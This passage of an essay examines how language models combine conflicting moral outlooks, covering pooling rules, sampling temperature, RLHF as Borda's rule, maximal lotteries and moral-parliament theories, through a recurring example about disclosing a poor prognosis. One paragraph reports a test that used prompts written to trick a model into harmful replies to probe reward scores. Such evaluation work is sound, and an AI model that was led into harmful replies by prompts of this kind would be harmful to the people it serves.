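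Cai and colleagues report an earlier proof that a rule can do better than 3 in general only if it sometimes chooses an option that is nobody's favourite. Their own rules come from a variant of the game behind maximal lotteries. In the simplest version, one player chooses a lottery and draws twice from it, the other player names a single alternative, and a random voter picks a favourite among the three. At equilibrium, no alternative the second player could name is the favourite more than a third of the time. The group then draws one winner from the equilibrium lottery.

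In the prognosis example, choosing S for certain fails this test, since 40% of the weight is on outlooks that prefer T to S. The lottery that passes gives S probability 0.7, T 0.2 and W 0.1. It is worth 0.76 to the truth-first outlook, 0.59 to the comfort-first outlook and 0.45 to the family-first outlook. Each of them values it more than the ballot draw but less than S for certain.

This version has a distortion of 7/3, and a refined version by Cai and colleagues lowers it to 2.1248. No rule that uses only rankings can go below 2.1126. According to *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026), the lowest distortion such a rule can achieve is between 2.1126 and 2.1246.

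How much these guarantees mean for moral outlooks depends on whether moral preferences behave like distances, and those in the prognosis example don't. If a person's distance from an option is 1 minus the value they give it, a truth-first person is 0.2 from S, and a comfort-first person is 0.3 from S and 0 from W. The truth-first person should then be at most 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5 from W, but the example puts them at 1. People can all find the same compromise nearly ideal and still strongly object to one another's favourites, which would be impossible if their preferences behaved like distances.

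With the costs as given, the draw's cost is 2.0 times that of S, which happens to be within the bound. If everyone valued S at 0.99, the rankings would be the same and the ratio would be about 57. The rival approach allows any values but rescales each voter's to add up to 1. Shah notes that its worst case grows as the square root of the number of alternatives for the best rules that use chance, and as the square of that number for the best rules that don't.

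### Averaging probabilities or multiplying them

A language model provides probabilities instead of ballots, so rules that combine probabilities suit it more directly than voting rules do. Linear pooling, the averaging that a mixture does, is one of them. Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted geometric mean instead, which means raising each probability to the power of its author's weight, multiplying the results and rescaling them to add up to 1:

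p(x) = (1/Z) · Πₒ p(x | o)^wₒ

Here Z is the sum of the products over all x. Suppose each author writes their favourite with probability 0.70, S with 0.25 and the other two options with the small probabilities in the table.

| | T | W | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-first author (weight 0.40) | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Comfort-first author (weight 0.35) | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Family-first author (weight 0.25) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
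| Linear pool | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Multiplying the authors' probabilities favours whatever no author is very unlikely to write. All the authors give S probability 0.25, so its average and geometric mean are both 0.25. For T the average is 0.29, but the geometric mean is only 0.70^0.40 × 0.02^0.60 = 0.083, because two authors hardly ever write it. The geometric means for W and F are 0.077 and 0.066. The four geometric means add up to 0.476, so after normalization S has probability 0.25 / 0.476 = 0.53.

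Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) show in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that the linear and logarithmic pools are optimal by different criteria. Both criteria use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse one distribution is than another at predicting texts drawn from that other. The linear pool is the single distribution that best predicts texts drawn from the authors. The logarithmic pool is the distribution whose own texts are least surprising to the authors by this measure. Pre-training uses the first criterion, which is why it pushes a base model towards a mixture.

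The last step inside most networks works by multiplication, however. The network adds up scores for each candidate token and converts the totals into probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that this amounts to logarithmic pooling of the components that contributed the scores. These components need not correspond to authors, and training adjusts them until their combined output matches the mixture as closely as it can. Pooling token by token also differs from pooling whole answers, because the probabilities are rescaled at every token.

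Logarithmic pooling requires much more information than the draw. To sample from the pool, a program must compute Z, which depends on each author's probability for every possible answer, including answers the author has never written.

It also lets any author with positive weight veto an answer, because if one author gives the answer probability zero, the pool does too. A fanatical outlook with a weight of 0.001 that would never write S could remove S entirely, even if every other author almost always wrote S. Under linear pooling, the same outlook could lower the probability of S by at most 0.001.

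### Whether the authors gain from pooling

In Lee and colleagues' model, an author's probabilities are also the author's preferences, so an author's welfare from a text is the logarithm of the probability that the author would have written it. They chose this measure because training adjusts a language model to raise the log-probability of its training text. An author gains from joining a group if texts from the group's distribution give that author higher expected welfare than texts from the author's own distribution.

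They prove that under linear pooling no one can gain without someone else losing. They attribute this to linear pooling being equivalent to random dictatorship (in a looser sense than Gibbard's), since the draw may pick an author whose preferences are sharply opposed to everyone else's.

The result also has a short explanation. When an author is drawn, the others judge that author's texts by their own log-probabilities. No distribution gives an author's texts a higher average log-probability than the author's own does. So unless all the authors have the same distribution, the weighted average of their welfare is lower in the pool than when each writes alone, which means at least one author loses.

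Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only with three or more possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the pool's probabilities always lie between those of the two authors. If both authors lean the same way, the less certain one gains and the more certain one loses. If they lean opposite ways, both lose.

With three outcomes, logarithmic pooling can raise both authors' expected welfare if they share a favourite. Suppose two authors each write S with probability 0.70. One gives T 0.299 and W 0.001, and the other does the reverse. Each nearly vetoes the other's second choice, so the logarithmic pool gives S 95%. Each author's expected welfare rises from −0.62 under their own distribution to −0.53 under the pool. Linear pooling would leave S at 70% and lower their expected welfare to −1.47.

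The three authors in the prognosis example are less fortunate:

| Author | Writing alone | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-first | −0.78 | −2.16 | −1.91 |
| Comfort-first | −0.78 | −2.27 | −1.95 |
| Family-first | −0.78 | −2.47 | −2.03 |

All three prefer the logarithmic pool to the linear one, but each would rather write alone. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because S is worth only −1.39 to each of them. To match the −0.78 they get by writing alone, each author's own favourite would have to come up at least 59% of the time, which is impossible for three different favourites at once. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of agents.

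Comparing the pool with writing alone is a demanding test, because people who write alone have their own way entirely. The measure of welfare is also debatable, because how often someone writes about something is a poor guide to how much they want it done. A physician may write many pages about withholding bad news in order to condemn it.

Richard Ngo, one of the paper's authors, has raised a different objection to settling disagreements by lottery. He is interested in the idea that an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, which he calls coalitional agency. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and plan to merge into one agent. If the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight, and with equal weights every split is equally good. Tossing a coin to decide whose wishes it follows would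 be fair, but the loser would gain nothing by keeping the agreement and would have a strong reason to break it.

Ngo thinks sums also depend on trust, since agents usually learn how much another agent wants something by asking, and that agent may lie. He expects voting to be the most suitable way for such agents to combine their values, and the method he discusses is the random ballot, so he seems to regard the loser's temptation as a drawback to weigh against the honest voting that the ballot encourages.

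In the prognosis example, the temptation to break the agreement is much stronger after a draw than after a compromise. If the draw picks W, a truth-first doctor who tells the woman everything anyway gains 1. If the group has compromised on S, the same breach gains the doctor only 0.2, while comfort-first people would gain 0.3 and family-first people 0.4 by insisting on their own favourites.

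## How sampling settings and later training change the rule

Sampling from a base model amounts to drawing one author's ballot at random only if the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Most programs alter the probabilities before sampling, and the assistants people use have had further training that changes the model's own probabilities. These changes usually produce a different rule, often one that social choice theorists already know.

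### Temperature and cut-offs

The most common adjustment is temperature, a number that sets how strongly the program favours probable tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Suppose each option in the prognosis question is a single token, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At temperature 0.5, the program squares these to get 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, then divides each by their sum.

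Many programs also keep only the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a set share, then discard the rest and rescale. With a cut-off of 75%, T and W together just reach the limit, so F is discarded.

| Setting | T: tell her everything | W: withhold it | F: let the family decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
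| Temperature 0.25 | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| Temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, cut-off at 75% | 53% | 47% | 0% |

Near temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is plurality rule. Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results between the ballot draw and plurality, and they reduce the chances of small outlooks the most. An outlook with a tenth of the weight and a single rival comes up 10 times in 100 at temperature 1 and about once in 100 at temperature 0.5. Temperatures above 1 raise the chances of small outlooks, and at 2 the three options get 37%, 34% and 29%. No temperature can produce S (ask her how much she wants to know), because its probability starts at zero and any positive power of zero is zero.

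Lowering the temperature also gives voters a reason to lie. At a temperature of 0.25, an honest family-first ballot is worth 0.19 to the family-first voter. If that voter puts W first instead, W comes up 84% of the time, and the result is worth 0.25 to them. Gibbard's theorem implies that a lie of this kind exists. The sharpened rule never picks an option that everyone ranks below another, and such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a random dictatorship with fixed weights. Sharpening makes each outlook's chance depend on how the others have voted, so the weights aren't fixed.

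### Longer answers and repeated samples

When answers are longer than one token, the program applies the temperature to each token in turn, so the wording affects which answer it gives. Suppose truth-first authors write "Tell her everything", comfort-first authors write "Leave it unsaid" and family-first authors write "Leave it to her family". The first word is "Leave" with probability 0.60 and "Tell" with probability 0.40. At a temperature near 0, the program picks "Leave" and then "unsaid", which has probability 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 after "Leave it". It therefore recommends W, although T is the most probable complete answer. At temperature 0.5, T falls to 31%, while W gets 46% and F 23%. The 75% cut-off, which removed F in the one-token version, removes nothing here because neither "Leave" nor "unsaid" reaches 75% alone.

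An outlook therefore becomes more likely to be sampled at low temperatures if its authors begin the way many others do, and less likely if they begin in many different ways, neither of which depends on how many people hold the outlook.

Voting over samples avoids this problem. The program answers the question many times at temperature 1, groups the answers by what they recommend, and returns the most common recommendation. This is plurality again, whatever a paper calls it, provided the answers are sorted correctly. When the leading recommendations are close, identifying the leader reliably takes many samples. T is the most common recommendation only about 70% of the time with 100 samples, and about 97% of the time with 1,000.

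### Fitting one score to many raters

When a model is trained as an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the raters who compare answers replace the authors as voters, and their choices determine the score. For simplicity, suppose the raters hold the three outlooks in the same proportions as the authors did.

The standard way to fit the score is the Bradley–Terry formula, under which answer a beats answer b with probability

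e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r is the score. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher one a 73% chance. The formula has no place for the fact that raters differ. It treats a 60–40 split as if every rater were slightly unsure.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda's rule. The proof assumes that each answer has its own freely adjustable score, that data are unlimited, and that the developers choose pairs of answers uniformly at random.

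Bradley–Terry scores fit the raters' choices best when no change to any single score would improve the fit. This happens exactly when each answer's fitted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher Bradley–Terry score has a higher fitted win rate, so the scores rank answers by their actual win rates. This is the Borda order, because an answer's average win rate is its Borda score divided by the number of rivals.

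In the prognosis example, the fitted scores are 0.52 for S, 0.00 for F, −0.21 for W and −0.31 for T. The averages match the raters' choices, but the individual pairs do not:

| S against | Share of raters who prefer S | Fitted probability that S wins |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| W | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A model that learns to maximise this score always answers S. Preference training can find the compromise that the ballot draw never picks, because comparisons between S and other options give some information about people's second choices, which an essay praising a favourite leaves out.

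But training can find the compromise S only if the base model sometimes writes it, because raters can only compare the answers they are shown. Developers also usually penalise the model for moving far from where it started. Under such a penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. If authors recommend their second choice one time in five, S starts at 20%, and with β = 0.25 it rises to about 80%.

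Borda's rule also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The fitted score therefore favours leaving the grant out, although reading about it would only briefly bore the majority and could decide whether a poorer student can afford to go. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid such errors if its only data are which answer each person preferred. In the prognosis example, S also has the highest sum of values, but nobody could work that out from the comparisons.

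The researchers tested the problem on a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Some raters judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful, but the score is fitted without a record of which instruction applied. The researchers then took prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply and checked how often each fitted score ranked the harmful reply above a safe one. This happened 52.4% of the time with the score fitted to the helpfulness ratings, 3.7% with the score fitted to the harmlessness ratings, and 25.1% with the score fitted to both.

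To fix this, they fit a spread of possible scores to each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread marks an answer whose ratings conflict. Judging each answer by the bottom hundredth of its spread cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions by two percentage points. This rule works more like a veto than an average, because an answer that scores very badly on one standard is rated low however well it scores on the other.

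### When preference training is still a lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They conclude that the standard way of pooling comparisons, without recording who made them, gives a model with the same expected effect on each person as a lottery over raters. For each question, the lottery draws a rater and gives the answer that rater would choose.

Their result covers questions with two possible answers, and the questions must come in the same proportions during training and use. Utilities must again be weighted sums of features of the answers. Finally, the trained model picks between the two answers at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one.

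The two results agree when we consider what happens to the scores after fitting. Suppose the model is given one of the six pairs of options in the prognosis example, with each pair equally likely. If it samples by the fitted probabilities, it picks S a third of the time, F a quarter, W 22% and T 20%. Drawing a random rater for each pair and following that rater's choice gives the same four figures. The two methods differ on single pairs. For example, the model picks S over T 70% of the time and a random rater only 60%, but the model picks S over F less often than a random rater does, which offsets the difference. Each outlook's expected value is therefore also the same under both methods.

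Choosing the answer with the highest fitted score gives the Borda winner, while sampling from the choice probabilities given by the same scores amounts to a lottery over raters. The difference is much like that between sampling at a temperature near 0 and at temperature 1. In practice, RLHF is closer to maximising, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards its highest-scoring answers.

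The lottery over raters also differs from the ballot draw in the options available. A truth-first rater who must choose between S and F picks S, so S comes up often when each question offers only two options. The same rater picks T when offered all four options, so S is no longer chosen.

Whether raters gain by lying depends on how reliably they choose. If each rater always picks the answer they prefer, and supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question, the lottery is a random dictatorship and nobody gains. Real raters choose less consistently when they care little, so consistent choices also signal a strong preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater can then always gain by pretending to feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that if the developer maximises the scores, raters have a different reason to lie, the one all voters have under Borda's rule.

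For any weights that the designer fixes in advance, Wojtowicz and colleagues can construct a group for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. In the typical bad case, a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly wants the opposite, so the draw usually follows the majority.

Researchers also measured the loss on people's real choices in four settings. The best possible choices would raise total welfare above what tossing a coin for each question gives, and the loss is the share of that gain that a random dictatorship with equal weights misses. The majority margin is the average gap, across questions, between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides.

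| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients for a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Two replies from a language model | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Two recipients for donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited, which is fair compared with an unlimited worst case. But the losses are still large, and they grow as people disagree more. The trolley problems, from the Moral Machine project, are the closest of the four to a clash of moral outlooks, and the lottery does worst on them. The food data come from only 19 people, so that figure is the least certain.

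Among the 2,387 raters in the language model data, some did worse than they would have with a coin toss under each of three rules: the random dictatorship, ordinary pooled training and the rule with the highest total welfare. When people's choices were almost perfectly consistent, the random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly in all four settings, so it gives up some total welfare for more equality.

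### Training towards a maximal lottery

Developers can also choose a voting rule and train the model to follow it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for the maximal lottery, which always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. They prove that a model follows this rule if a randomly chosen person prefers its answers to those of any rival model at least half the time. Several existing training methods approximate this by having a model compete against itself, and they need only the pairwise comparisons that developers already collect.

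They compared one of these methods with standard RLHF on a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and no assistant training. The task was to name a favourite colour. They invented a population in which 60% of people rank blue first, then red, then green, and 40% rank red first, then green, then blue, and drew 2,048 comparisons from it.

Red has the highest Borda score, 7 points to blue's 6, because nobody ranks it last. RLHF therefore made the model answer red almost every time, although most of the population ranks blue first. The contest method made it answer blue almost every time. When the researchers removed green, which everybody ranks below red, RLHF switched to blue and the contest method stayed with blue. In a third population, whose majority preferences form a cycle, RLHF made the model answer green almost every time, although nothing in the preferences favoured it, and the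 contest method gave each colour about a third of the answers.

In the five-person population, drawing a ballot at random would have given blue 60% of the time and red 40%. In the prognosis example, Borda's rule and the maximal lottery both choose S, so using one instead of the other would make no difference. The experiment also used three one-word answers to one prompt, which are very different from moral advice, and it doesn't show how well the method approximates a maximal lottery over long texts.

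### Keeping several scores

Another option is to fit a small set of weighted scores instead of combining the raters into one score, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) does. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the scores that favour one answer matches the share of raters who favour it. Each score is then used to train a separate version of the model.

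A single score can't match how raters split, because it must favour one side of every pair completely. If 60% of raters prefer S to T, a single score is off by at least 0.4, a squared error of at least 0.16. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of scores needed grows only in inverse proportion to the average squared error allowed. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add scores one at a time, fitting each to the disagreement that the earlier ones miss.

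They tried this on four collections of comparisons in which several raters had judged each pair. Sets of two to four scores were usually better calibrated than any single score could be, and the gains tapered off after about six. They also prove that removing scores most of the population would strongly reject reduces calibration only slightly.

If a program draws one of the versions by weight for each request, the result is a lottery again. For the prognosis example, a natural calibrated set has one score for each outlook, with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and drawing from it gives the ballot draw exactly. But other sets fit the same comparisons equally well. The table gives the rankings of the three outlooks and of a quite different group:

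| Ranking, best to worst | Weight in the prognosis example | Weight in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| T, S, F, W | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| W, S, F, T | 0.35 | 0 |
| F, S, W, T | 0.25 | 0 |
| S, F, W, T | 0 | 0.60 |
| T, W, F, S | 0 | 0.25 |
| T, W, S, F | 0 | 0.10 |

In both groups, 40% prefer T to S, 35% prefer W to S, 25% prefer F to S, and the other three pairs match as well. Yet nobody in the prognosis example puts S first, while 60% of the other group does. A developer with only the pairwise shares cannot tell the groups apart, and a draw from a calibrated set could return S anywhere from 0% to 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine how many people put each answer first. Asking raters to rank longer lists would help.

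They suggest drawing by weight mainly for creative work such as stories and pictures, where variety is welcome. They also suggest showing the user all the versions' answers, merging the answers into one statement, or letting the user choose a version. For highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer.

### Matching a population, and what assistant training does to the spread

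Drawing by weight serves an aim that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named distributional pluralism in *Position*. A model meets this aim if it is as likely to give each answer as a given population is. They contrast such a model with one that sets out every reasonable answer in one reply, and with one that faithfully takes on whatever perspective the user asks for. A model that matched the example's three outlooks in this way would reproduce the ballot draw on the prognosis question.

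Before a model can be matched to a population, someone must choose the population. In the Jeddah survey, the patient group was much more likely than the physicians to favour disclosing a poor prognosis, so a model could match either group but not both. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how a population's answers would split.

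They expected assistant training to narrow the spread, because nothing in it preserves the proportions that a model learns in pre-training. They tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions before and after assistant training and comparing the models' answer probabilities with how often real respondents chose each answer. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

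| Model | Distance from American answers before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

They made 24 such comparisons, using opinion surveys from Japan, the United States and Germany and a personality questionnaire, and the distance grew in 23 of them. The exception was GPT-3 on the questionnaire, and they were unsure whether OpenAI's two versions of GPT-3 were the same model before and after the later training. The answers also became more concentrated on a few options, as two earlier studies had found.

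These models date from 2024 or before, but the 2026 measurements by Kang, Wright and colleagues and by Graham and colleagues give similar results. A model can lose its spread of answers by settling into a single character that gives one answer, as the persona selection model would suggest, or by learning to give whichever answer scores best.

Raising the temperature recovers part of the spread. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this on a small assistant model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. The paper used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the response scale to turn one distribution into the other. The best single temperature reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. A separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11,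 but setting those required knowing the survey results in advance.

Temperature can't change the order of the answers. If an assistant gives T 5%, W 6%, F 10% and S 80%, no positive temperature will make T the most common. Jo therefore trained the model directly on the shares of respondents who gave each answer. On questions the model had not seen, the distance fell to 0.13, almost as low as with a temperature tailored to each question, which requires already having the results for that question.

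Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people name, for example, something that people read besides books. On new questions, training reduced the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the panel's only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of these questions, the model still produced no answer that anyone on the panel had given. Training on one topic helped with another only where people's opinions on the two are related. The model trained on the game show also lost much of its ability to write creatively.

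## Whether a lottery is a fair way to settle moral disagreement

A model trained to match a population's spread of answers gives every moral outlook a chance in proportion to its following. The usual case for calling this fair comes from writing about votes and scarce goods, and it has four premises:

1. Everyone in a group has an equally strong claim to influence its decision.
2. The group can't satisfy all of these claims at once.
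3. When a group can't satisfy equal claims, giving each an equal chance is a fair substitute.
4. Majority rule doesn't give everyone such a chance, because some people lose every vote.

Anyone who accepts all four has a good reason to draw a ballot, but each is open to doubt when the question is what to tell a dying woman.

### Equal chances as equal respect

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond brought chances into this debate with an objection to Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities. He imagined a society of two people with one benefit they can't share, which can either go to the first person or be decided by a coin toss. If both would gain equally, their expected utilities add up to 1 either way (1 + 0, or 0.5 + 0.5), so the two methods rank equally under Harsanyi's theorem. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. To agree with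 him, one has to drop Harsanyi's condition that the group's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, because those axioms imply that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either of them.

One objection to settling a dispute by coin toss is that once the coin has landed, one person has the benefit and the other has nothing, just as if nobody had tossed it. A loser who values tosses can therefore demand another. Defenders reply that the loser has already had the chance he was due. On this view, fairness depends on how an outcome came about as well as on who ends up with what.

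John Broome's "Fairness" (1990) explains why a lottery can be fair. Broome holds that people have a claim to a good when others owe it to them, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, they can't share it, but a lottery gives each a chance of getting it, which partly substitutes for a share. In *The equality of lotteries* (2008), the political philosopher Ben Saunders takes a similar view of school places, which Brighton and Hove in England allocated by lot despite a public outcry. Saunders calls an equal chance a surrogate for an equal claim and prefers a lottery to an auction because it excludes unjust influences.

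For Broome, fairness depends only on how candidates are treated relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as writing that if all the candidates get the same quantity of a good, "fairness has been perfectly achieved", even if the quantity is zero. Throwing away a kidney that several patients need would then be perfectly fair. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects that a theory of fairness shouldn't ignore whether people's claims are satisfied. Broome answers that waste is wrong for reasons other than fairness.

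On either account, a chance is a substitute for satisfying the claims. The prognosis example doesn't call for a substitute, because S (asking the woman how much she wants to know) is better than the ballot draw on all three outlooks. The group can come close to satisfying everyone's claims, so there is little reason to hold a lottery.

It is also unclear whether the outlooks have claims at all. A patient on a waiting list needs the kidney, whereas a truth-first essayist has nothing at stake in a stranger's prognosis. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) mentions proposals to give people a say in proportion to what they have at stake. On that principle almost all the influence would go to the woman, which leads back to S. The best reply, which Saunders emphasises, is that democracy means respecting people's judgement as well as serving their interests. This reply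 suits a town voting on its hospital's disclosure policy, since anyone in the town may one day be the patient. It suits a language model's advice about one patient much less well, particularly when the model weights outlooks by how much their followers have written.

### People who lose every vote

The premise about majority rule is the strongest of the four. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed electing legislators by drawing one ballot at random in each district. A 40% minority spread evenly over a state can lose every district under the usual rules, but under lottery voting it would win about four seats in ten on average. That average would not depend on where its members lived or how the districts were drawn.

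Over many draws, a lottery tends to give each party a share of seats roughly equal to its share of support. In a legislature of 100 seats, each filled by lottery, a party with 5% support in every district would win between two and eight seats with about 90% probability. It would win none less than 0.6% of the time, and winning none in two elections in a row would be almost impossible.

Saunders extends the idea to decisions themselves. Suppose eight people make eight decisions, and the same five always vote against the other three. Under majority rule, people get their way 40 times in total (5 × 8), but the three never do. If each side instead wins in proportion to its numbers, the total falls to 34 (5 × 5 + 3 × 3), but everyone gets their way sometimes. The three have no reason to see majority rule as fair, since they know before every vote that they will lose.

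However, a lottery gives groups proportional chances of winning, which don't guarantee proportional results. A group with a quarter of the voters has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of winning none of four decisions. Saunders accepts this on the grounds that even an unlucky minority has a real chance in the next vote.

Another objection is that majority support is evidence that a view is right. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time, while a randomly drawn ballot is right only 60% of the time. Saunders doubts that political questions meet these conditions and argues that many have a range of reasonable answers. For example, a reasonable society might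 keep the death penalty for murder, but not for shoplifting.

A lottery is easier to defend when the doctor's two options, T (tell her everything) and W (withhold it), are both reasonable, because drawing a ballot then wastes no evidence. If one of them is a serious wrong, the lottery is designed to select it a fixed share of the time. Saunders thinks there are right and wrong answers in ethics, and recommends lottery voting only within limits. It suits groups with a persistent minority and no terrible options, and works best when trust is high and stakes are low, as when friends choose a restaurant.

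### One person divided among moral theories

A single person can face a similar problem. Suppose a doctor is unsure which outlook is correct, and has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.40 in truth-first, 0.35 in comfort-first and 0.25 in family-first. Equal respect is no longer a reason for a lottery, because theories, unlike people, are not owed a turn. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask which action is appropriate for such a doctor.

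The simplest answer is My Favourite Theory, the view that people should follow the theory they have the most credence in. Under it, the doctor would choose T. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe this as giving the largest party absolute power. It is a dictatorship in Gibbard's sense, with the dictator chosen by credence instead of by lot. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, with the other 60% divided among three views that forbid eating the pork pie. Under her favourite theory she should eat the pie, though she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong.

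The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions at 9% each, and 10% in egoism would have to follow egoism. Plurality voting has the same weakness when an option splits in two. Defenders of the rule have proposed a test of when two versions count as one theory, but Newberry and Ord think the test has problems.

### The moral parliament

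In his 2009 blog post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what they decide. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This resembles random dictatorship, but the delegates negotiate first, so the ballot drawn may name a compromise.

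The prospect of a lottery gives a majority a reason to negotiate. Suppose truth-first has 60% of the delegates and comfort-first has 40%. If the option with the most votes wins, the truth-first delegates get T without negotiating. If a lottery follows the vote and each side votes for its favourite, the expected value is 0.60 for the truth-first delegates and 0.40 for the comfort-first delegates. If they all agree to vote for S, those values rise to 0.8 and 0.7, so both sides should take the deal.

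Saunders reports an objection that points the other way: a lottery rewards extremism, because people have less reason to compromise when they have a chance of getting everything they want. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on whether deals are binding. In the 60–40 parliament, truth-first delegates who promise to vote for S and then vote for T get 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.92, more than the 0.8 they get by keeping the promise. Saunders suggests public voting, so that each side can see whether the other keeps its promise. The imaginary parliament needs some equivalent, such as a rule that delegates keep their word.

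In Bostrom's proposal, the delegates act as if votes set probabilities, but "unbeknownst to the delegates" the option with the most votes always wins, so no lottery is held. This avoids sometimes doing what hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord adopt the same device and point out that a real parliament would soon notice the deception.

The device can be unfair to a minority. Suppose truth-first has 90% of the delegates and comfort-first has 10%. The two sides might agree that all the comfort-first delegates and two ninths of the truth-first ones will vote for S, so that T gets 70% of the vote and S gets 30%. Under a lottery, this deal would raise truth-first's expected value from 0.90 to 0.94 and comfort-first's from 0.10 to 0.21. But the option with the most votes wins, so T is certain to be chosen, and the comfort-first delegates have given up their chance of W and get nothing in return.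 Every deal that truth-first would accept leaves T with at least half the votes.

Small parties do better when a parliament decides many issues together, because they can trade votes. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism lives selfishly but donates some income to the causes utilitarians consider most urgent. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time misses good trades, while one that settles all of a life's decisions at once is too complicated to use. Separate decisions can also form a Condorcet cycle.

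A base model does the reverse of all this. It runs the lottery every time, and its authors never meet to bargain.

### The lottery as a fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, work out the bargaining mathematically. Each theory has a value dᵢ for what happens if the talks fail, called the disagreement point. The standard solution, named after John Nash, chooses the option or lottery that maximises

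Πᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ

where uᵢ is the value of the result to theory i and pᵢ is one's credence in the theory. Since the talks are imaginary, nothing fixes what failure would mean. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and random dictatorship.

With random dictatorship as the fallback, the theories in the prognosis example start from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.355. S gives them gains of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.245, whose product is 0.28. No other option or lottery gives as high a product, so the doctor should choose S. The result is the same if the fallback is each theory's worst outcome.

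Bargaining leads back to the lottery when no compromise option is available. Suppose a doctor with credence of 0.60 in truth-first and 0.40 in comfort-first can choose only between T and W, and each theory's fallback is its worst outcome. If q is the probability of T, the product is q^0.60 × (1 − q)^0.40, which is largest at q = 0.60, so the bargain is the same as the random dictatorship. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for any two theories that disagree about two options.

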